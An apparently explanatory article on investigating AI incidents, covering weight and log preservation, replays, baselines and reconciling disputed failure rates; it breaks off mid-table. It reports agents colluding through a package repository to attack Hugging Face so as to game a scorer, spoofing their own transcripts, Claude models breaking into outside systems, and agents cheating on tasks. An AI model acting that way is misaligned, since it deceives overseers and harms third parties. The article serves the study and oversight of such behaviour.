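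Developers often let API customers request a dated version of a model, which protects against silent updates until the developer retires that version. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. This promise covers Opus 4.7, but it may not cover the early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth Claude incident, which was a checkpoint (a copy saved during training). The promise also doesn't give outsiders a right to run old models.

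When a developer learns of an incident, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the model's weights file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. Investigators who get access months later can then check that they have the same file.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, outside investigators got much evidence but not the model they would have needed for re-runs. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used a software package repository as a message board. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mostly hoping to learn how an automated scorer would judge their hacking exercises.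 Many had exercises that could not be solved in the permitted way.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. But about 95% of the agents ran on what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", or HPIM, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

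Nobody can measure how often HPIM would make the same choices until OpenAI unlocks it. Locking away a model that has just hacked another company is a reasonable precaution, and encryption presumably leaves the weights intact. Once the model is unlocked, investigators could restart agents on isolated machines from the moment they found the board, then remove the other agents' messages or tell the agents that Hugging Face was off limits. The agreed scope left out much of what such tests could answer. It excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, and how it arose in training.

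The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also limits what investigators can measure. OpenAI found most of them by searching for the board's address, so they are a poor guide to agents that never found the board. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. To measure how often an agent with an impossible exercise attacks someone, investigators would also need the uneventful runs.

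Some transcripts were also inaccurate because the agents had tampered with them. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to show one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have returned "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of spoofing in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of these were small tests, but METR couldn't rule out subtler spoofing.

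Spoofing does less damage to a prefix replay than to a full re-enactment. The transcript records the result the agent saw, so a replay would still give the model the input it had during the incident. A re-enactment based on that transcript would run the wrong command.

Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because resets of an agent's working environment erased its recent activity. The resets also returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, so a replay from a later point could still be accurate. However, a count of harmful actions in the transcripts would be too low.

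To replay an agent for more than one step, investigators would also need the board as it stood at that moment. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Investigators would also need to match the agent's remaining budget. When an experiment was likely to ruin the exercise of the agent running it, agents recruited others that had little budget left, and one that still had a large budget hesitated before agreeing. A replay that gave every agent a full budget might therefore produce more refusals.

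The investigators couldn't read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They spent about $400,000 in free API credits, and OpenAI raised their usage limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. Semafor, a news outlet, saw the episode as a test of whether people can rely on AI to counter rogue AI, and judged that the AI had fallen short. Sol was also one of the models under investigation. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's premises, would have avoided that conflict of interest without sending confidential transcripts outside the company.

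### What investigators ask for and what they get

METR had published its own proposal for such investigations the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The table compares its requests, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what OpenAI provided:

| METR's request | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not HPIM |
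| See complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

METR still called the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had twice invited the team back to fill gaps in its data, and METR took no payment beyond the API credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR reports that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged worrying that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and said this worry affected some judgement calls in the drafting. An accident board with legal powers would have less reason for this concern.

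People outside the investigation have much less to work with. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt it gave the agents. METR says OpenAI told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. That description isn't enough for a re-run, given how much small changes to the instructions affected the shutdown tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report mostly didn't answer the most important questions, especially about the company's decisions and safety culture.

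Access has since improved, but less than OpenAI promised. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies.

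Under the new terms, METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and choose its own experiments. It could therefore measure failure rates at different stages of training, which was impossible with HPIM. But the agreement covers one selected training run, so it doesn't guarantee access to a model that causes a later incident.

The terms of publication matter as much as access to the model. Apollo Research, another of the four organisations, can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal.

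Anthropic has expanded evaluators' access faster than it has released evidence to the public. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. In October, the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers move faster.

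That reason is much weaker for failure rates, because a developer could publish its counts and its definition of failure without revealing how it trained the model. Anthropic went further for the Mythos 5 incident and released the full transcript, so anyone with access to a suitable model can try their own replays.

METR had not published its report on the four Claude incidents by early December 2026. Its initial agreement with Anthropic, announced on September 9, was for eight weeks and could be extended. Anthropic has said it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. For re-runs, METR would also need access to the internal research model and the early version of Opus 4.6, neither of which is available to the public.

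### Legal duties to keep evidence

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems of that kind.

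Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that the early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the transcript before anyone looked for it.

Two other parts of the Act come closer to what re-runs need. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission can also request access to a general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, to evaluate it. Neither provision clearly requires a developer to keep a working snapshot of every version it has used.

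A court can order a company to keep much more. In May 2025, a judge in the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered conversations that users had chosen to delete, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this overrode the privacy choices of people outside the lawsuit. The duty to keep new logs ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

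An order like this preserves conversations but not the model that produced them, so if the developer has deleted the weights, lawyers can read the logs but can't re-run them. Removing identifying details can also make the prompts look artificial, which is a risk in *DelusionEval* too. Investigators could avoid that problem by running their tests on the original logs inside the developer's systems and taking away only the counts.

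A narrower order would also resolve much of the privacy objection. After a specific incident, a court could require the developer to keep the weights, the settings, the conversation involved and a random sample of other conversations for comparison. The sample might be a few thousand conversations, so the order would affect far fewer people than one covering nearly every ChatGPT user.

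## What should a model's failure rate be compared with?

Suppose investigators have the right weights and a complete log, re-run an incident prompt 500 times, and find that the model gives dangerous advice in 4% of runs. They still can't tell from that rate alone whether the model is unusually bad. If the previous version also failed 4% of the time, the latest update isn't to blame. If competing models fail 30% of the time, this one is better than they are, though it may still be too dangerous to use. And if a pharmacist would make the same mistake once in 1,000 answers, perhaps the company shouldn't have given the job to a model. Product law has its own rules about which alternative counts, but an investigator can make all of these comparisons.

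### Earlier versions

Comparing a model with an earlier version can show whether an update made a failure more common, which is called a regression. Both versions need to be tested with the same prompts, settings and grader, so an old published rate is rarely good enough. If both versions really fail in 10% of runs, but last year's grader caught 60% of failures and this year's catches 95%, the measured rates will be 6% and 9.5%. The newer version will appear to fail over 50% more often, although the difference comes entirely from the grader.

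"The same settings" is ambiguous if the developer changed the system prompt along with the model. Running both versions with one system prompt isolates the effect of the new weights, while running each with its own prompt compares what users received. Investigators can do both by testing each model with each prompt. If the old model fails 1% of the time with the old prompt, and the new model fails 1% of the time with the old prompt but 4% with the new one, the new prompt is the likely cause of the increase.

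*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a controlled comparison of two sibling models on identical tasks in identical environments. The multi-step tasks give agents tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

Results on the incident prompt alone can't establish a regression, because investigators chose that prompt because the new version failed on it. A fair test also needs similar prompts chosen without regard to their results.

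Testing many kinds of failure produces false alarms too. If a developer compares two equally safe versions on 17 independent benchmarks, using 95% intervals, there is about a 35% chance that at least one will show an apparent regression.

### Paired testing

In a paired test, every model gets the same inputs, and the investigator compares the results input by input. In an invented example, two models each answer the same 200 prompts once:

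| | B fails | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A passes | 4 | 156 | 160 |
| Total | 28 | 172 | 200 |

Model A fails on 20% of the prompts and model B on 14%, a difference of 6 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the margin of error is 7.3 points, so the interval for the difference runs from −1.3 to 13.3 points and includes zero.

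But the models agree on 180 prompts, which contribute nothing to the difference. Only the 16 prompts where A alone failed and the 4 where B alone failed matter. With b and c for those two counts and n for the number of prompts, the paired margin is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 4.3 points. The interval is now 1.7 to 10.3, so the same answers support the claim that B fails less often. Without pairing, each model would have needed about 580 prompts to get a margin that small.

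Testing the models on the same prompts helps little unless they tend to fail on the same ones. When each model answers each prompt several times, the investigator can calculate the difference in failure rates on each prompt and treat those differences as the data. For agents, the shared input should normally be the starting task, because a transcript written by one model can distort another's behaviour.

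### Competing models

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched a public comparison on December 1, 2026. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one example, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent had the job of clearing space in a shared cache, and it deleted a 9.1-gigabyte file that another team still needed. The results for 20 models include:

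| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each score is the average of the model's cheating rates in 25 scenarios across 11 environments. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had only one variant, each model would have had 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Some scores, such as 4.1%, are not multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably had several variants, which would give each model more than 125 runs.

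That is enough to separate the top of the table from the bottom but not to rank adjacent models. The gap between Astra and Sol could come from a 7.5-point difference in a single scenario. Faisal gives the interval for Opus 5.5 as 1.2% to 7.8%. If Astra cheated in 2 of 250 independent runs, Newcombe's method would give an interval of −0.3 to 7.0 points for the difference between Astra and Opus 5.5, which just includes zero. A paired analysis of the 25 scenarios might show whether their rates differ.

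The drop from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5 is large enough that it's probably real for these scenarios. It's harder to judge whether the improvement extends to other tasks, because 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents. Gray Swan also weights the scenarios equally, regardless of how often they come up in real use, so a company whose agents mostly clear caches should care much more about the cache scenario than about the average.

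The ranking also depends on which failure is measured. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An investigator who wants to know whether a model's competitors would have avoided an incident needs a test of the kind of failure involved, not a general safety ranking.

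Mixing rates from different testers is even worse. UK AISI counts behaviour as cheating when a model goes outside the stated scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. Deleting the other team's file might not count under that definition if the instructions didn't cover it. AISI also describes its rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists three results for cheating on Cybench, a hacking benchmark: 0.3% of all logs in one audit, 3.4% of successful runs in another, and 37.1% of successful runs in Kouremetis's own. Comparing one model's rate from the first audit with a rival's from the third could make the rival look over a hundred times worse. Even within the third audit, the rate falls to about 15% if the denominator is all runs instead of successful ones.

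### Models tuned to the test

The main problem with comparing models is that a developer can improve its model's score on a known test without making the model equally safe elsewhere. It could train on the test's prompts or close copies, or add a line to the system prompt. In Kouremetis's experiment with 22 models, increasingly strict instructions not to cheat cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Such an instruction is a real improvement if every user gets it, but not if the developer adds it only for the test.

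Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. However, closed models run on their developers' servers, so developers still receive the prompts whenever Gray Swan runs the test. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to developers, and Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* advertises comparisons between a developer's checkpoints and rival models. If a developer kept adjusting its model until it passed similar private tests, the model would probably do better on the public tests than on real work. Nothing suggests that any developer has done this to cheat, and the same adjustments could make the model safer in general.

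Leaks are a known problem in tests of ability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched its own logs and found agents using leaked solutions and gaming the graders.

Once an incident transcript is public, as the Mythos 5 transcript is, later models may learn from it during training. A later model that behaves perfectly in replays may therefore have learned only to recognise that incident. Investigators can check by writing fresh scenarios with the same structure but different names, tools and details, then running both the earlier and later models on the original and fresh scenarios. Suppose the earlier model fails 40% of the time on the original and 38% on the fresh scenarios, while the later model fails 1% and 12% of the time. The improvement likely to carry over to real use is the drop from 38% to 12%, which is still large but much smaller than the drop from 40% to 1% on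 the original.

### Human drivers

The most developed comparison between an AI system and people comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
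|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The first step in making the comparison fair is to use the same unit for both rates. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles that crash, so the human rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Counting crashes would nearly halve the human rate, because the average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles.

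Location matters even more. The human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo uses crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The last step is to compare crashes of similar severity. Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, while many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries show large reductions without any such adjustment, so the overall conclusion doesn't depend on it.

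Waymo calculates its intervals by assuming that crashes occur randomly at a constant average rate. The 95% reduction in serious crashes corresponds to 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance variation in those 3 crashes gives a range of roughly 85% to 99% for the reduction. Waymo shows that collecting more human data would barely narrow such a range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. Similarly, if investigators have 40 runs of the incident model and its competitor fails about as often, increasing the competitor's runs from 400 to 40,000 narrows the interval for the difference by only about 5%.

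Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo acknowledges several gaps. It can't match its driving to human driving by time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. It doesn't have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo has no suitable public data on sober drivers or professional taxi drivers. So the results show that Waymo's cars crash less than the traffic around them, which is the right comparison for judging their effect on the roads, but they don't show that the cars drive better than a careful professional.

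An overall average can also be the wrong benchmark for one incident. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear ones, some of which may be other drivers' fault. An investigator of a rear-end crash should start from the 48%. The averages also combine every software release to date, so an investigator can't use them to tell whether the release involved in a crash was worse than earlier ones.

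### Why chatbots are harder to compare with people

Waymo's comparison is possible because public agencies count both the crashes human drivers have and the miles they drive. Nobody keeps equivalent records of people doing most of the tasks that chatbots do. A pharmacy might record its pharmacists' serious mistakes, but it doesn't count the questions they answer over the counter, so there is no way to calculate their error rate.

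It's also unclear which people to compare a chatbot with. Waymo's benchmark is the driving that would otherwise happen. For someone who asks a chatbot about a missed pill at 3 a.m., the alternative might be a telephone helpline, a web search or a guess. A chatbot's advice could be much worse than a pharmacist's and still better than what most of its users would otherwise have relied on.

Whether a model fails more often than a person can depend on the unit of exposure. If a chatbot gives bad advice in 2% of messages and a typical conversation has five messages, up to about 10% of conversations contain bad advice. A nurse who gives bad advice in 5% of consultations looks worse than the chatbot if its failures are counted per message, but can look better if they are counted per conversation.

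Investigators can measure a human baseline by sending professionals the same messages and having graders assess all the answers without knowing who wrote them. For example, 40 pharmacists could answer 25 messages each. If 10 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, the Wilson interval would be 0.5% to 1.8%, or wider if the mistakes came mostly from a few pharmacists. The test should let the pharmacists ask follow-up questions, as they would at work. They may still be more careful than on a busy afternoon, which would make the measured human rate too low. Rare mistakes are mostly impractical to measure this way, because at two minutes an answer, 30,000 answers would take 1,000 hours of professional time.

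Measuring how often humans make the same mistake takes far fewer people when the failure is common. Investigators of the Claude incidents could have given human security testers the same prompt and simulated internet that the models received in the re-enactments. If many of the testers had also broken into a third party's system, that would have been strong evidence that the exercise was at fault. If none of 50 had, the human rate would probably be below about 6%, and the exercise alone couldn't explain why Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs.

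## Why do developers, plaintiffs and journalists report different rates?

Waymo had to put its cars' crash rate and human drivers' crash rate into the same unit before it could compare them. The two sides in a dispute about an AI model rarely put their failure rates into a common unit, so their published figures can differ by a factor of thousands even when nobody has miscounted.

### Newspaper articles copied word for word

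In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. According to Legal Dive, the complaint included dozens of examples of wholesale copying from Times articles. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such copying was a "rare bug" and that the Times had "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts" (Fortune, 2024). A month later it told the court that the examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts", in a motion quoted in *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024). OpenAI also said the Times had to give the model parts of the articles it wanted reproduced.

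The Times answered that it had needed to prompt ChatGPT with only the first few words or sentences of an article, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). That answer did not settle how many attempts it took. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that two years later OpenAI was still asking the court for the prompts and outputs behind the examples.

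OpenAI's claim implies a rough failure rate. If "dozens" means 24 to 100 examples and "tens of thousands" means 10,000 to 100,000 attempts, the Times succeeded between roughly once in 100 attempts and once in 4,000. The prompts it settled on may have worked more often, since the attempts probably included early experiments that failed.

OpenAI prefers to count ordinary conversations. It offered to run the search itself and produce only the relevant conversations before the court made it hand over 20 million, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of word-for-word copying in the 20 million, a rate of 0.00012%, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports.

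A third possible denominator is the number of conversations relevant to the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's outputs. When it was resisting the order, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with those claims, which leaves fewer than 2,000.

| Denominator | Rate of copying |
|---|---|
| Attempts by someone trying to get an article | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 4,000 |
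| Conversations relevant to the publishers' claims | More than 1 in 100 |
| All sampled conversations | 1 in 830,000 |

Even the lowest rate amounts to a lot of copying at ChatGPT's scale. If people send it 2.5 billion prompts a day, and the average conversation has five prompts (a guess), that makes 500 million conversations a day. At a rate of 24 in 20 million, about 600 of them would contain copied text. Because of chance variation in a count of 24, the number could be anywhere from about 400 to 900.

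The publishers also dispute the sample. In a motion for sanctions, The New York Times (2026) asked the court to stop OpenAI from relying on it, partly because OpenAI had failed to preserve output logs. News organizations allege that OpenAI destroyed about a third of all user conversation data in the month after the lawsuit began. They also argue that people using ChatGPT to get around a paywall were the most likely to delete their chats, according to *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. This could make the measured rate too low. But if a third of all conversations had disappeared, and copying was ten times as common in those as in the rest, the true rate would be 4.8 per million instead of 1.2, which is still rare.

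The two sides also define copying differently. The sanctions motion covers both memorized text and "grounding", in which ChatGPT bases an answer on an article it has just looked up. OpenAI treats web browsing as a separate feature, and the 24 cases include only verbatim text. In its October brief, summarized in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates.

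Which rate should count depends on the legal question. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in similar cases.) For that question, the rate per determined attempt is much more relevant than the rate in ordinary use, and exact extraction probabilities would be better still. The rate in ordinary use is the better guide to how many readers used ChatGPT instead of paying for the Times. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and were still waiting for one in early November, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

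### Harmful advice to teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. For its report *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and sent each one 20 times to GPT-4o through the API at a temperature of 1. People labelled every response, counting it as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. They judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

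CCDH also describes this result as harmful responses to "53% of prompts", but 53% is the share of responses that were harmful. The share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response was 60% (36 of 60). All 638 harmful responses came from those 36 prompts, which failed in 89% of runs on average. Because runs of the same prompt usually gave the same result, the 1,200 responses provide less information about similar prompts than 80 independent responses would. The margin of error is at least 11 percentage points, compared with 3 if the runs had been independent.

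The researchers also used the prompts in ChatGPT itself, posing as three 13-year-olds, and got harmful responses to 45 of the 60. CCDH suspects that hidden instructions made the chat version more compliant than the API. The difference could also arise because the researchers got round refusals in the chats by claiming a request was for a friend or a presentation.

OpenAI's initial reply did not directly address the findings, according to Global News (2025). In October, OpenAI published its own figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). About 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures measure how often users raise the subject, not how often ChatGPT answers badly, so they aren't comparable to CCDH's 53%.

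OpenAI published failure rates from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The August version of GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour in 23% of them, and the October version in 9%. OpenAI warns that these rates don't represent ordinary traffic, because it chose examples likely to cause failures. It reported that the failure rate in ordinary traffic had fallen by about 65%, but didn't give the rate before or after.

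An investigator would need that missing rate most. If 0.05% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages concern suicide, it receives about 1.25 million such messages a day. OpenAI's figures are compatible with a failure rate of 9%, which would mean more than 110,000 bad answers a day, and with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,250.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, compares the same two versions on other sets of prompts. The failure rate fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on prompts about self-harm intentions, and from 19.5% to 11.0% on requests for instructions. Both reductions are a little under half, compared with about 60% in the difficult conversations. The tests also put the older version at a disadvantage, because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly.

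CCDH had tested GPT-4o, and OpenAI was mostly describing changes to GPT-5. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* does describe harmful answers from GPT-5 in ChatGPT that September. But CCDH picked out the 20 most harmful responses from two conversations, so that test gives no failure rate. CCDH published its original 60 prompts, so running the October model on them would be an easy way to connect the two sets of figures.

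### An advertised error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. These two limits are equal. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading statement produced by the model.

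In 2024 the Texas attorney general alleged that Pieces' figures for its hallucination rate were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. The attorney general's announcement didn't include a competing rate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately.

An outsider can't tell who was right without knowing what counted as severe, who checked the summaries, and what denominator Pieces used. The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, the advertised limit works out to about 54 severe errors across 5.4 million summaries. If it was per statement, and each summary contains 20 statements, the limit works out to about 1,080. By the rule of three, somebody would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to put the rate below 1 in 100,000.

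The settlement addressed this problem without determining the rate. Pieces must either define the metrics in its advertising (Manatt, *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*) or have an outside auditor substantiate its claims (Kelley Drye, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). An auditor would be more useful to a hospital, because a clearly defined figure can still be wrong.

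### Sexualized images from Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce huge numbers of sexualized images of real people. X restricted the feature in January. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters then tested whether Grok would still make such images without the subject's consent. It did so for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second, according to Malwarebytes. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

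The rate fell from 82% to 67% between the rounds, but the Newcombe confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 31 percentage points. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* rightly notes that changes in the model or chance could explain the fall.

Other researchers sampled images that Grok had already posted. CCDH randomly selected 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualized. That scales up to about 3 million, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which scales up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000 for that estimate, and mistakes by the AI tools that helped classify the images could move it further.

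The New York Times reported a lower total of 1.8 million. Some of the gap arises because the Times's figure covers nine days and CCDH's covers eleven, but the daily averages still differ, at 200,000 and 273,000. The Times also counted only images of women, while CCDH included men and children. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand.

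Reuters's 82% is the share of abusive requests that Grok complied with, while CCDH's 65% is the share of Grok's images that were sexualized, which depends heavily on what users ask for. Suppose 65 of 100 requests are for sexualized images. If Grok complies with all 100, the share is 65%. If it refuses four in five of the sexual requests, it produces 13 sexualized images and 35 others, so the share is still 27%. Refusals reduce the total number of images as well as the number of sexualized ones, and anyone who counts only posted images will miss the refusals.

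CCDH also didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so some of its 3 million images might not count as failures under Reuters's definition. In a smaller study, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin found that nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts asked for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. That share doesn't show how many of the requests Grok fulfilled.

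Only xAI has the full record of requests, including the ones Grok refused. The company answered Reuters's questions with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", according to dev.ua. It gave Reuters no rate of its own to compare with the outside estimates.

### Converting between denominators

In an invented example, a million people use a chatbot, and each sends 20 messages a week. Two thousand of them send ten messages each about mixing medicines, and nobody else mentions the subject. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 5% of its replies to those messages and never otherwise. If replies fail independently, the same behaviour can be reported in five ways:

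| Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Messages about mixing medicines | 5% |
| All messages | 1 in 20,000 |
| Users who ask about mixing medicines, per week | 40% |
| All users, per week | 0.08% |
| Days | About 143 dangerous answers a day |

A developer would probably quote the second row and a campaigner the third, and both would be correct. The second row is 5% × 1/1,000, because one message in 1,000 is about mixing medicines. The third is the chance of at least one dangerous answer in ten such messages, which is 1 − 0.95¹⁰.

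A failure rate over all messages often can't be converted back into a rate for one subject, because 1 in 20,000 overall could equally come from a 0.01% failure rate on a subject that makes up half of all traffic.

Examples chosen from many attempts need a conversion too. If a prompt produces a failure once in 400 attempts on average, a person who tries it 1,200 times has a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. One example may be enough for a complaint, but a reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will naturally assume that the failure is common.

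### How to reconcile two estimates

An investigator faced with two rival rates could work through these steps:

1. Ask each side to write its rate as a fraction, with a definition of failure, a unit for the denominator, the model version, the dates and the interface. The dispute over Pieces might have ended here.
2. Have both sides exchange all their prompts and outputs, including the attempts that failed.
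3. Have each side grade a random sample of the other's outputs without knowing how the other graded them. Even experts will disagree on some. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.
4. Agree on a protocol, then run both sets of prompts together on the same snapshot, through both the API and the product that people use.
5. Use the developer's logs to weight the results by real traffic, and report whatever gap remains.

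Suppose a campaign group reports a failure rate of 40% and the developer reports 0.1%. Changing one thing at a time might account for the whole 400-fold difference:

| Change | Failure rate |
|---|---|
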